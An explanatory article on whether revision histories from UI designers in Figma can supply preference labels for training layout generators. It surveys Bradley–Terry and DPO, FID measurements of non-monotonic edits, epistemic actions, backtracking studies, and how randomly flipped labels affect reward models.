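# Learning preferences from human revisions that do not steadily improve

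## How a history of edits becomes a training signal

Preference learning trains machine-learning models on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. Researchers have applied it to chatbots, image generators, robots and page layout. The judgements usually come from paid labellers, who look at two answers and pick one. Revision histories are another possible source. People who repair a machine's draft leave a series of versions, and each could be read as a judgement that the one before needed improving. But the later of two versions may well be worse, because people try things out, undo them, and break one part of a design to fix another.

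The most detailed records of edits come from app screens. In a typical session, a designer opens the design program Figma and finds a rough phone screen captioned "Screen displaying user information in a dating application". The screen was generated by PLay, a diffusion model (a model that starts from random noise and cleans it up in stages) that Cheng, Huang and colleagues described in *PLay* (2023). PLay outputs a list of boxes rather than pixels. Each box has a class, such as "button" or "image", and four coordinates on a grid 36 units wide and 64 high. Some boxes are misaligned and others have the wrong class. The designer moves, resizes, relabels, adds and deletes boxes until the screen looks coherent, with no time limit. A plug-in logs every operation and the resulting layout.

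Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human Revisions for Improving Text-to-Layout Models*, collected sessions like this from four professional designers. The median session lasted 503 seconds. The average log held 889 edits, with a standard deviation of 612, and the average screen grew from 10.4 elements to 15.8. Dividing the mean number of edits by the median session length gives a rough rate of 1.8 edits a second, which is faster than anyone makes design decisions. The rate is this high partly because adding one element can produce separate log entries for creating it, sizing it and moving it into place. Xie and colleagues found the logs so wordy that they kept only every tenth state.

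Li, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Revision Matters*, repeated the exercise with a dataset about five times as large. This section uses their notation, in which the draft is $S_0$, the finished design is $S_n$, and the versions between them are $S_1, S_2$ and so on. The ordered list $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$ is the revision history, and a step is the move from one recorded version to the next. If a log keeps only every tenth state, a single step covers ten operations. Each version can be a screenshot, design code, or both.

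### From comparisons to scores

Preference learning uses preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same request and a label marking the better one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. They had labellers pick the best of four text continuations, then fitted a reward model to the choices. A reward model is a network that takes a request and an output and returns one number, higher for better outputs. Once fitted, it can score a generator's outputs during training without a person judging each one.

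Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $A \succ B$ means that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. Suppose a reward model gives the finished dating screen a score of 2 and the draft a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would pick the finished screen. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

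Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. With the scores above, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the label had named the draft as the winner, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the draft's score up and the finished screen's score down. Nothing in the formula allows for a mistaken label.

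The model is old but still in use. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert reports that almost everyone still reduces rankings to a chosen and a rejected item and trains on those. A single score makes sense if preferences are stable and consistent, but he thinks they are neither, because they shift with framing and drift during labelling. A designer who has worked on a screen for eight minutes may not want quite what they wanted at the start.

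### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a generator can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual goal of earning high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage of training. That goal has a known best solution, and rearranging the solution expresses the reward in terms of the generator $\pi$ itself:

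$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In this formula $x$ is the request, $y$ an output, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the reference holds the generator back. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which is hopeless to compute. But it depends on the request alone, so it takes the same value for both members of a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin, the score difference the model assigns between the preferred output $y_w$ and the rejected output $y_l$:

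$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the generator's own probabilities used in place of scores. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default. Suppose the reference gives the finished screen's code a log-probability of −40 and the draft's code −42, and training moves these to −37 and −44. The finished screen's log-probability has risen by 3 and the draft's has fallen by 2, so the margin is $0.1 \times (3 + 2) = 0.5$. The implied chance of preferring the finished screen is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is about 0.47. Before training, the margin was zero, the implied chance was 0.5, and the loss was about 0.69.

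Each update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the update depends on $\sigma(-m)$, here 0.38, which grows as the model's ordering conflicts more with the label. Giving the most conflicting pairs the largest updates is sensible if the labels are right.

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that practitioners did not find data and settings that made DPO work until about autumn 2023, after which its use spread quickly. DPO remains the usual starting point, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which proposes a refinement that scores individual tokens, calls it the foundation of modern preference methods. For interface design, DPO mainly requires a generator that can assign a probability to a whole output, such as a language model that writes a screen as code.

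### What a single history can yield

None of these formulas settles which pairs to feed in. The dating-app session could supply several kinds of training signal:

- A comparison for every step. Each version beats the one before it, $S_{i+1} \succ S_i$, and $n$ steps give $n$ pairs. These are step-level preferences. A bolder variant also pairs versions that are not neighbours, always favouring the later one.
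- The end against everything else. Xie and colleagues trained one of their reward models this way, treating the final layout as better than every intermediate one and drawing no distinction among the intermediates.
- One comparison of start and end, $S_n \succ S_0$. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, had designers at Apple correct generated screens in a drawing program, and made each original and its correction into one pair.
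- A distance to the end. Here each version gets a number in place of a win or a loss. Xie and colleagues used the Chamfer distance, which matches elements of each layout to their nearest counterparts in the other and totals the gaps. They also tried the time the designer still needed to finish. A reward model learns to predict the number, and a smaller one means a better layout.
- The finished version as an example to imitate. The generator trains on $S_n$ directly, and no comparison enters into it. Li and colleagues built their models on this idea, some with earlier versions as extra input.

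The first option is attractive because it produces many pairs. Designers in the study by Wu and colleagues took an average of 3.45 minutes to revise one screen, and each revision produced one pair. The same designers could rank existing screens at 4.8 a minute, and over the whole study they made 1,063 rankings and only 64 revisions. By contrast, a log of 889 edits provides 889 step-level pairs from a single sitting, with no extra work for the designer.

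Step-level pairs also make it easier to tell which change mattered. Between $S_0$ and $S_n$, the dating screen has gained half a dozen elements, its crooked margins have been fixed, and most of the boxes have moved. A label on that pair shows that the screen improved overall, but the learner has to guess which changes helped. Two neighbouring versions may differ by only one box, in which case the label can only be about that box. Lambert describes such fine-grained feedback as a richer signal that is harder to collect, but an edit log seems to collect it as a by-product of ordinary work.

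Edit histories yield less usable training data than their version counts suggest. Xie and colleagues report 8,694 unique layouts from 836 sessions, or about ten per session, even though the average thinned history has 88.9 versions. Presumably many neighbouring versions have the same layout, since Figma logs a change of colour or font even when the boxes stay where they were. Other versions are unfinished, with a new element created but not yet sized or placed. Versions that do differ often differ very little, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that pairs of similar outputs most often lack a clear right answer. When the researchers themselves chose among four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on two of their tasks, compared with 25% for guessing.

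### The assumption that later means better

Step-level labels need no annotators if we assume that a later version is better than an earlier one. Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021) stated this assumption explicitly as a hypothesis in *Learning From Revisions* and tested it. They used revision histories from Kialo, a debating site where users propose rewordings of one another's claims. They collected 210,222 pairs of neighbouring versions, then added non-neighbouring pairs on the same assumption, for a total of 377,659. Two of the authors checked a random sample of 315 pairs by hand and judged the later version better in 292 (93%) and worse in 6.

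The Kialo result is good, but it probably doesn't carry over to design logs. Every edit in the Kialo data had passed a moderator whose job was to reject bad ones, and the average claim had gone through 1.7 revisions. A Figma file can record hundreds of operations, and no one approves each one. Li and colleagues report that designers often try changes and later revert them, and that measured quality does not rise steadily over an edit history.

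A single reverted edit shows, without any measurement, that the assumption that each version is better than the last can fail. Suppose the designer adds a second photo to the dating screen $S_0$, giving $S_1$, then dislikes the photo and deletes it, giving $S_2$. The time-order rule produces the labels $S_1 \succ S_0$ and $S_2 \succ S_1$. Because $S_2$ is identical to $S_0$, the second label means $S_0 \succ S_1$, which contradicts the first. No scoring of the two layouts can satisfy both labels.

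### Measuring quality along the way

To find out how often the assumption fails, researchers need some measure of quality for unfinished designs. The common choice is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced for image generators. It measures how far one set of images is from a reference set, and lower is closer. The procedure passes every image through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and keeps the features from a late layer. It then summarises each set by the mean of those features and their covariance (how they spread and vary together), and computes

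$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\Sigma$ a covariance. With only one feature this reduces to the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. If one set has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the other has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the distance is $9 + 1 = 10$. For layouts, researchers first render the boxes as pictures.

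FID scores sets of images and can't grade a single design, because one image has no spread to compare. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each measurement, while the PLay experiments used 1,024 layouts and Li and colleagues used 512. FID values are also hard to compare between studies. Finished human layouts scored 63.1 against other finished human layouts in Xie and colleagues' study, and about 6 in Li and colleagues'.

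A lower FID does not always mean better design. When Cheng and colleagues asked 28 designers to compare layouts from PLay with those from an older model, the designers preferred the model with the lower FID. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, report the opposite for photographs. Giving the image generator Stable Diffusion more steps to clean up each picture raised an automatic score of individual image quality but made FID worse. They traced two thirds of the increase in FID to a drift towards simpler pictures with a single subject, which made the set as a whole less like the reference photographs. For revision histories the reference set is finished designs, so FID can measure how close several hundred half-edited screens are, as a group, to finished work. It cannot show whether $S_{413}$ improved on $S_{412}$ in one designer's file, which is what a step-level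 label has to get right.

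## How far real revision histories depart from steady improvement

Li and colleagues checked whether interface designs get steadily better while designers work on them. They followed Xie and colleagues' procedure, logging the work of four professional designers as they repaired PLay's screens in Figma with ready-made elements from Google's Material 3 design library. After filtering, the dataset, RARE+, held 5,500 histories for training and 742 for testing.

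To track quality over time, they divided each history into five stages, pooled the layouts at each stage, and computed the FID between each pool and the finished designs.

| Stage | FID to finished designs | Change from previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ($S_0$) | 47.2 | |
| 25% of edits | 63.3 | +16.1 |
| 50% of edits | 37.8 | −25.5 |
| 75% of edits | 21.2 | −16.6 |
| Finished ($S_n$) | 6.5 | −14.7 |

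Over the first quarter of the edits, the screens moved away from finished work, and FID rose by 16, or about a third. It then fell at every later stage, and by halfway the screens were closer to finished work than the drafts had been. A revision history is non-monotonic if quality sometimes falls from one version to a later one. Li and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, but the largest that Xie and colleagues give for similar layouts is 4.5, so the rise is probably real.

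Other designers seem to work in a similar order. *ReVISit 2* (2025), which presents a framework for running user experiments, describes a study in which 20 experts designed patterns for bar charts, pie charts and maps while software logged what they did. They typically began by looking through the default pattern sets, then refined individual patterns, and finally tried the design on other data. Two of them got high-quality results by working differently. If designers explore first and tidy up later, we would expect an early dip.

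### What five averages leave open

The scores describe pools of layouts, so different sets of histories could produce them. Most screens may have become a little worse in the first quarter, or a minority may have become much worse while the rest improved.

The later stages can also contain many backward steps. If each edit raises a screen's quality by one point with probability 0.55 and otherwise lowers it by one point, nearly half of the edits make the screen worse. Yet over 200 edits it still gains 20 points on average, and the later version beats the one from 200 edits earlier about nine times in ten. The smooth fall from 63.3 to 6.5 is therefore equally compatible with step-level labels that are barely better than chance and with labels that are nearly all correct. Neither Li and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report the share of single steps that made a screen worse, which is needed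 for learning from individual steps.

Closeness to finished work is also an imperfect measure of quality. A screen with six spare buttons along the bottom looks unlike any finished screen, even if the designer has just found the button they want. The designer's final version also counts as the target, even if a late change made the screen worse.

The measurement does support the weaker claim that later stages usually score better than earlier ones. Of the ten possible pairs of the five stages, the later stage has the better score in nine. Li and colleagues designed their models on a similar assumption, that the next step need not improve a design but later versions should be better on average over a long stretch. They thought it too difficult to define a reliable reward between individual edits.

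### How long the histories are

In RARE, the earlier dataset from Xie and colleagues, logs averaged 889 edits, but 300 and 1,500 were both ordinary lengths, so a quarter of a history could be about 75 edits or 375. A few sessions took far longer than the typical eight minutes. Excluding changes such as colour and font, 89.7% of the edits rearranged elements and 10.3% resized them.

Most edits in a log move a box. A designer can move a box, look at it and move it back within seconds. According to Li and colleagues, this trying and reverting can spread over several hundred edits in RARE+.

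### Trying something in order to see it

Li and colleagues describe designers who put several candidate elements on the working layout to compare them, then keep only their favourites. The layout is cluttered until they remove the rest, but comparing real elements is easier than imagining them.

The classic study of this behaviour, *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994), used the video game Tetris, in which players turn and shift falling pieces to fill rows. It distinguished pragmatic actions, which bring the player closer to the goal, from epistemic actions, which mainly make thinking easier by reducing what the player has to remember, the number of mental steps, or the chance of a mistake.

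Kirsh and Maglio's evidence was that players made more moves than they needed. A piece with four orientations should take 1.5 turns on average if the player decides where it goes before turning it. Players turned such pieces more than that, and sometimes began before the whole piece was visible. Turning a piece on screen could take as little as 100 milliseconds. From a pilot test with three players, Kirsh and Maglio estimated that turning it mentally took 800 to 1,200 milliseconds.

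Kirsh and Maglio acknowledge that a single rotation can serve both purposes, so their clearest example involves sideways movement. In about 1% of drops, the player first pushed the piece all the way to a wall and then brought it back, apparently to count columns. These drops were longer than usual, from an average height of 19 or 20 squares, compared with 13 to 16 for drops in general. Moving away from the target column cannot be progress towards it, and players did this most often when they were most likely to misjudge the column.

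Afterwards the piece is back where it started, but the player knows more. Kirsh and Maglio concluded that a model of planning has to track what the player knows as well as where the pieces are, or it will treat useful moves as wasted. *Transposing human action research to design* (2025) applies their distinction to digital design. The distinction fits the reverted photo on the dating screen well. $S_2$ is the same layout as $S_0$, but the designer has seen the alternative and rejected it. An edit log records the layouts but not what the designer learned.

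It is less clear whether skilled people do more of this. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (1996), Maglio and Kirsh followed two beginners through about 20 hours of Tetris each. For the player whose data they present in detail, the share of pieces with extra turns rose from 4% to 5% and then 7% as he improved. The extra turns were most common for certain shapes and came before he would normally have settled on an orientation, so they were probably not simple slips.

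Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found the opposite in 173 games, most recorded at tournaments, by 59 players. They tried five definitions of a complementary action, and the best players made few under every definition. With the loosest definitions, the rate rose among weaker players before it fell. From practice time and scores, they judged that the 1996 players were near the bottom of their own sample's skill range, so both results could be right.

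Their evidence is stronger than a single player's record, and it is a reason not to assume that professionals experiment more than beginners. But the result may not apply to design, because hesitating hurts a Tetris player, whereas the RARE designers had no time limit and could undo anything.

### How often people go back

*A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* describes undo as a safety net that also lets people try out different approaches and backtrack. In *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, Yoon and Myers (2014) measured how often programmers backtrack during real work, using 1,460 hours of editing logs from 21 people. They split each program into its grammatical parts, followed the history of each part, and looked for places where the code had returned to an earlier state. They found 15,095 cases, or 10.3 an hour, ranging in size from a single character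 to thousands of characters.

In 34% of the cases, the programmer restored the code by deleting or typing it by hand. A filter that looked only for undo commands would miss about 5,100 cases. In 9.5% of the cases, the programmer selectively removed an older change and kept newer ones. The program's ordinary undo command could not have done this because it reverses changes in order, starting with the newest.

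The same problem comes up in painting. Myers, Lai and colleagues point out in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* that ordinary undo doesn't help someone who dislikes one thing they painted but likes what they painted after it. Their prototype lets a painter remove the brush stroke for a nose and keep the strokes that followed. The resulting picture may not match any earlier version, so a search for repeated states could miss the reversal.

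At the programmers' rate, an eight-minute design session would contain one or two reversals. Designers may well go back more often, since much of their work is judging how things look. Either way, the number of reversals is a poor guide to the number of false labels, because one abandoned idea can take dozens of edits to build, and every one of those edits might have made the screen worse.

People also return to an earlier version because they pressed the wrong thing. Akers, Jeffries and Winograd (2012), in *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, proposed logging undo and erase operations to find faults in software, because trouble with a program's controls often leads people to undo or erase. If one designer drags the wrong box and presses undo, and another tries a box in a new position, dislikes it and presses undo, their logs could be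 identical. The intermediate version was probably bad in both sessions, but only the second designer was judging the design.

### Changes that are worse until they are complete

Some backward steps are part of a planned improvement rather than experiments or mistakes. Suppose the dating screen has a button at column 4 of the 36-column grid and a photo at column 24, and the designer wants to swap them. The designer moves the button first, and it lands on top of the photo, so the screen is worse for one step. Then the designer moves the photo to column 4, and the screen is better than it has ever been.

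Time order gives a false label for the first move and a true one for the second. Neither move is undone, so a filter for reversals would keep both labels. A distance-based score improves with each move, even though no one would want to use the screen as it stands after the first. Each box starts 20 columns from its final position, so the total distance is 40 at the start, 20 after the first move and 0 after the second.

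Larger changes can stay in this condition for longer. The average RARE screen gained five or six elements, and each new element needs space. A designer may have to move a whole column of boxes down to make room for a new heading, which leaves a gap until they add it. The same difficulty can arise when someone corrects a robot arm by hand and fixing one part of its motion disturbs another.

### Goals that change during the work

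Tetris players also change their minds about where a piece should go. In an example from Destefano and colleagues, a player moves a T-shaped piece three columns to the right, towards a gap where five of its edges would fit against the pile. The player then moves it all the way to the left and turns it three times. Only four edges fit there, but the piece completes two rows and earns 100 points. The moves to the right didn't help the piece reach the left side or give the player any information useful for the new placement. The player most likely spotted a better place after starting to move the piece.

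A second example is harder to interpret. The player turns the piece, moves it to the right-hand wall, and then moves it three columns back. These key presses could reflect either the wall-counting habit that Kirsh and Maglio described or a change of plan. This ambiguity is why Destefano and colleagues needed five definitions.

Designers change their goals on a larger scale. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) studied product managers and designers using tools that generate screens from written requests. Users of one tool, Stitch, revised their prompts many times and compared screens between rounds. Some participants added requirements partway through, including an advanced filter, a dashboard-style layout and a map view.

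A designer might replace a tidy list of restaurants with a rough map after deciding that the screen should show a map. The new version is worse by the old goal but better by the new one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each version one score for a given request, so it cannot represent a judgement that depends on when the designer made it. RARE+ designers worked from a fixed prompt, which should have limited changes of purpose, but they could still change their minds about style.

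### Several editors with different aims

Each RARE history comes from one designer, but many public revision histories have hundreds of contributors. In *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, Reid and Neubig (2022) collected 2.5 million revisions from Wikipedia and 2.3 million from 700 Python projects on GitHub. They introduce the work by saying that most original content develops through many iterations, "with each more refined than the last".

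That description is doubtful for a page that anyone can edit. One editor adds a paragraph, another removes it, and the first puts it back. Time-order labels from this exchange contradict each other, just as they did for the designer's photo, but each editor's opinion may never have changed. The conflict is between two people's preferences, and asking later readers which version they prefer might not settle it. Reverts on Wikipedia are useful evidence about quality, but the time-order rule counts both the removal and the restoration as improvements.

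The assumption does little harm to Reid and Neubig's own model, which predicts the next edit whether or not that edit improves the text. If editors often undo one another, the model can learn that pattern. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next edit) fell by up to 11.3% when its input included earlier edits as well as the current text. People's next edits seem to depend partly on what they have already tried, and a learner given only one pair of neighbouring versions lacks that information.

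### Log entries that were never versions

Some backward steps exist only because software records work in smaller units than people think in. For example, RARE has separate log entries for creating, resizing and moving one new element. Xie and colleagues allowed for this when they made synthetic histories for training, counting one time step for a deleted element, two for a revised element and three for an added one. After the creation entry, the screen shows the new element with the wrong size and position. No designer would propose that screen, but a step-level rule labels it as better than the version before.

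Software can group such changes while it records them. The charting tool in *RaivenTracks* (2026) waits until the user has paused for 300 milliseconds before recording an undo step, so dragging a slider produces one step instead of one for every value it passes. It stores larger changes of direction separately, in a branching tree of versions. A pause is only a rough guide to intention, though, because someone can stop to think halfway through moving a box or make two unrelated changes in quick succession.

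In *FigmaTrace*, Deshpande, Fujinuma and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 200 hours of expert work in Figma and found that, on average, 95% of the actions were stray mouse movements or hovering. They removed purposeless mouse movements and actions that changed fewer than one pixel in 2,000. Then they had a Gemini model divide the videos into phases such as creating components or gathering references. The model did this three times, aiming for 3, 6 and 12 phases, and they kept a boundary only if at least two runs put it within 30 seconds of the same place. The whole process compressed the raw events 179-fold and left 3,469 sequences.

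Where they made the cuts affected what a model learned. One model averaged 63.8% across six tests of operating software after training on sequences cut by phase, and 56.3% after training on sequences cut wherever the maximum length ran out. It scored 58.8% without either kind of training. Most of the gap between the two methods came from a single test with Android apps. Without that test, the averages are 56.7% for cutting by phase, 54.1% for cutting by length, and 54.0% for the original model. The model was learning to imitate actions, so this is indirect evidence about preference learning, but it suggests that arbitrary step boundaries can waste data.

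A phase may contain many separate choices. Son, Choi and colleagues (2025) sought smaller units in *ClearFairy*. They had 12 interface designers talk aloud while working in Figma, and their software grouped the designers' actions, remarks and resulting designs into decision steps. A single step could include noticing that a page title lacks emphasis, making several adjustments to it, and explaining that the change makes the hierarchy clearer.

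The published dataset has 417 decision steps, or about 35 per designer. If a RARE session involved a similar number of decisions, each decision would take up about 25 log entries. This estimate is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that keeping every tenth state, as Xie and colleagues did, would still split a typical decision into two or three pieces. Some of those pieces would end before the decision was fully carried out.

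Better boundaries would not reveal the designer's reasons. Son and colleagues judged that the designers adequately explained 13.9% of their decisions when they talked aloud, and 83.2% when software prompted them with questions and suggested reasons to confirm or correct. The RARE plug-in did not prompt designers for reasons, so when a designer deletes a photo from a screen, the log records the deletion but not the reason.

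## What backward steps do to a preference learner

An edit log doesn't show which changes made the screen worse, so a learner that assumes each later version is better trains on some false labels. These do surprisingly little harm if they are random but can do much more if they follow a pattern. Most of the theory covers only the random case.

### Labels that flip at random

In the simplest model, every label has the same chance of pointing the wrong way, whatever the pair. That chance is the flip rate, $\varepsilon$. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, the recorded label can favour A in two ways. Either the person preferred A and the label is right, or the person preferred B and the label is wrong. Adding the two gives the observed probability:

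$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If two screens have a true score gap of 1, then $p \approx 0.73$. With a flip rate of 0.2, the observed probability is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.73 \approx 0.64$. The Bradley–Terry model turns a probability back into a gap by taking its log-odds, $\log\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)$, so even with unlimited data, the learner would put the gap at about 0.57 instead of 1.

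Backward steps preserve the order of the scores as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, because $\tilde p$ is then above one half whenever $p$ is. But they shrink large gaps more than small ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a gap of 3 comes out as 1.22, and no gap can come out above 1.39. This limit exists because the loss gives more weight to labels that conflict with the current scores. At a fitted gap of 1.39, each false label pulls on the scores four times as hard as each true one, but there are four times as many true labels, so the pulls cancel.

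*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) analysed the same model as a way to protect privacy, since a person who reverses some answers at random can deny any one of them. The paper proved that the log-odds shrink to at most $1-\varepsilon$ of their true value. The bound is loose here, as it would allow a gap of 0.8.

Because the shrinkage is uneven, noisy gaps no longer add up. If three screens are spaced one point apart, the gap between neighbouring screens comes out as 0.57 and the gap between the first and last as 0.99, when it should be 1.14. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of log-odds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Here they sum to 0.15. The misfit is small, and the fitted scores still put the three screens in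 the right order, but other kinds of error violate the condition by more.

Experiments mostly agree with the formula. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0 and 50% of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot replies, then trained reward models on the result. For small gaps, the formula predicts that the margin halves at a flip rate of 25%. It actually halved at 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. Random errors already present in the original labels shouldn't move the halving point, because the two shrinkage factors multiply to give $(1-2\varepsilon_1)(1-2\varepsilon_2)$.

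Accuracy, which depends only on the order, barely changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly slow decline on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when coin tosses replaced a quarter of the labels, and to 0.757 when they replaced half. A coin toss is right half the time, so these correspond to flip rates of 12.5% and 25%.

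Wu found that the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped, so the model was relying more on length as the labels became less reliable. He also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies. The model trained with half the labels swapped picked replies that were no better than random ones. Yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

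### What random flips cost in data

Enough true labels will outvote the false ones. How many it takes depends on how far the observed probability is from one half:

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Among $n$ labels, the share favouring A typically differs from $\tilde p$ by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For the pair with $p \approx 0.73$, it takes about 19 correct labels to make the signal twice as large as this noise. A flip rate of 0.2 cuts the signal to 0.6 of its size and raises the number of labels needed to about 52. The number needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is a factor of 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 at 0.4, and 100 at 0.45.

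Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived this cost for DPO, using a loss that corrects for a known flip rate. With $n$ pairs and $d$ parameters, the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

$n$ has to grow with the square of the first factor to keep the error steady. The 2023 privacy paper also has a lower bound that rises in the same way when $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, so better algorithms can't remove the extra error when labels are nearly random. Both results assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

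Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied ordinary DPO and two related methods with no correction for flipped labels. Training stops after a limited number of steps, as is usual in practice. In their model, the examples form two clusters in the network's internal representation, one for each preferred answer, and labels flip independently at rate $\varepsilon$. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate on new examples stays near zero until $\varepsilon$ is close to one half. Otherwise, the number of examples needed grows at least roughly as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, where $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are.

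They checked this by training the language model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour. Accuracy on the set with well-separated clusters withstood more flipped labels, while accuracy on the other soon began to decline steadily. Neighbouring versions of a screen often differ by a single box, so they probably resemble the second set.

Extra pairs also bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that the improvement in a generator grows roughly as

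$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far training may move the generator from its starting point. The reasoning resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before.

The same scaling holds in theory when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and are sometimes wrong, though the guaranteed gain is smaller. To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a large reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained smaller models on the labels. The square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and 95% to 96% with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the error-free ones.

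Xie and colleagues recorded 836 sessions. Taking one start-to-end pair from each session gives 836 pairs, while labelling every step in the full logs would give about 743,000, or 889 times as many. If all those labels were equally good, $\sqrt{\log M}$ would be 42% higher.

They are unlikely to be equally good. The theorem requires labels to be independent once the true scores are fixed, and whoever chooses the pairs to know nothing about quality. Designers break the second condition with nearly every edit, because they base the next version on what they think of the current one.

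### Why neighbouring versions make the worst pairs

A simple random walk shows how much the distance between versions matters. Each step changes a screen's quality by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. After $k$ steps, the average gain is $0.1k$, but the standard deviation is only $\sqrt k$, because ups and downs partly cancel. The later version is therefore better with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt k)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

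| Steps apart | Chance that later is better | Flip rate of "later is better" | Comparisons needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.46 | 158 times |
| 10 | 62% | 0.38 | 16 times |
| 100 | 84% | 0.16 | 2.1 times |
| 400 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.1 times |

The last column uses the random-flip formula, so it is only a rough guide. By that guide, the 889 step-level labels from an average session are worth about six correct ones.

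Pairs of neighbouring versions have a second problem, even if every label comes from a careful human judge. Xing shows that the number of labels needed to tell which of two versions is better is proportional to $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the gap between their scores. Cutting the gap from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by a hundred. Even more are needed if people don't look closely. A label near 50–50 can mean that two versions are equally good, or that one has a serious fault that people tend to miss.

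*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret, which is the quality lost by trusting the learned scores instead of the true ones. The bound is tighter when preferences are clear. Without any assumption about clarity, it is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the scores. As the best option's lead over the alternatives becomes clear-cut, the bound approaches the squared error itself. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 in the first case and nearly 0.001 in the second. The result is about how clearly people prefer the best option, and it doesn't directly show which pairs to collect.

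Some less distant pairs are also worth having. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which proposes a way to choose pairs for labelling, recommends pairs that differ widely in their features but whose outcome is still in some doubt. It compares a pair with a predictable outcome to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. For a single feature under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is most informative when the score gap is about 2.4 and the better version wins 92% of the time. The gap between neighbouring versions is much smaller than that, but the gap between a rough draft and a finished screen may well be larger.

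The random walk assumes that each step is independent of the one before. A revert breaks that assumption because it exactly reverses the effect on quality of the change it undoes. Two versions 40 steps apart may be the same screen, in which case the learner gains nothing from the extra distance between them.

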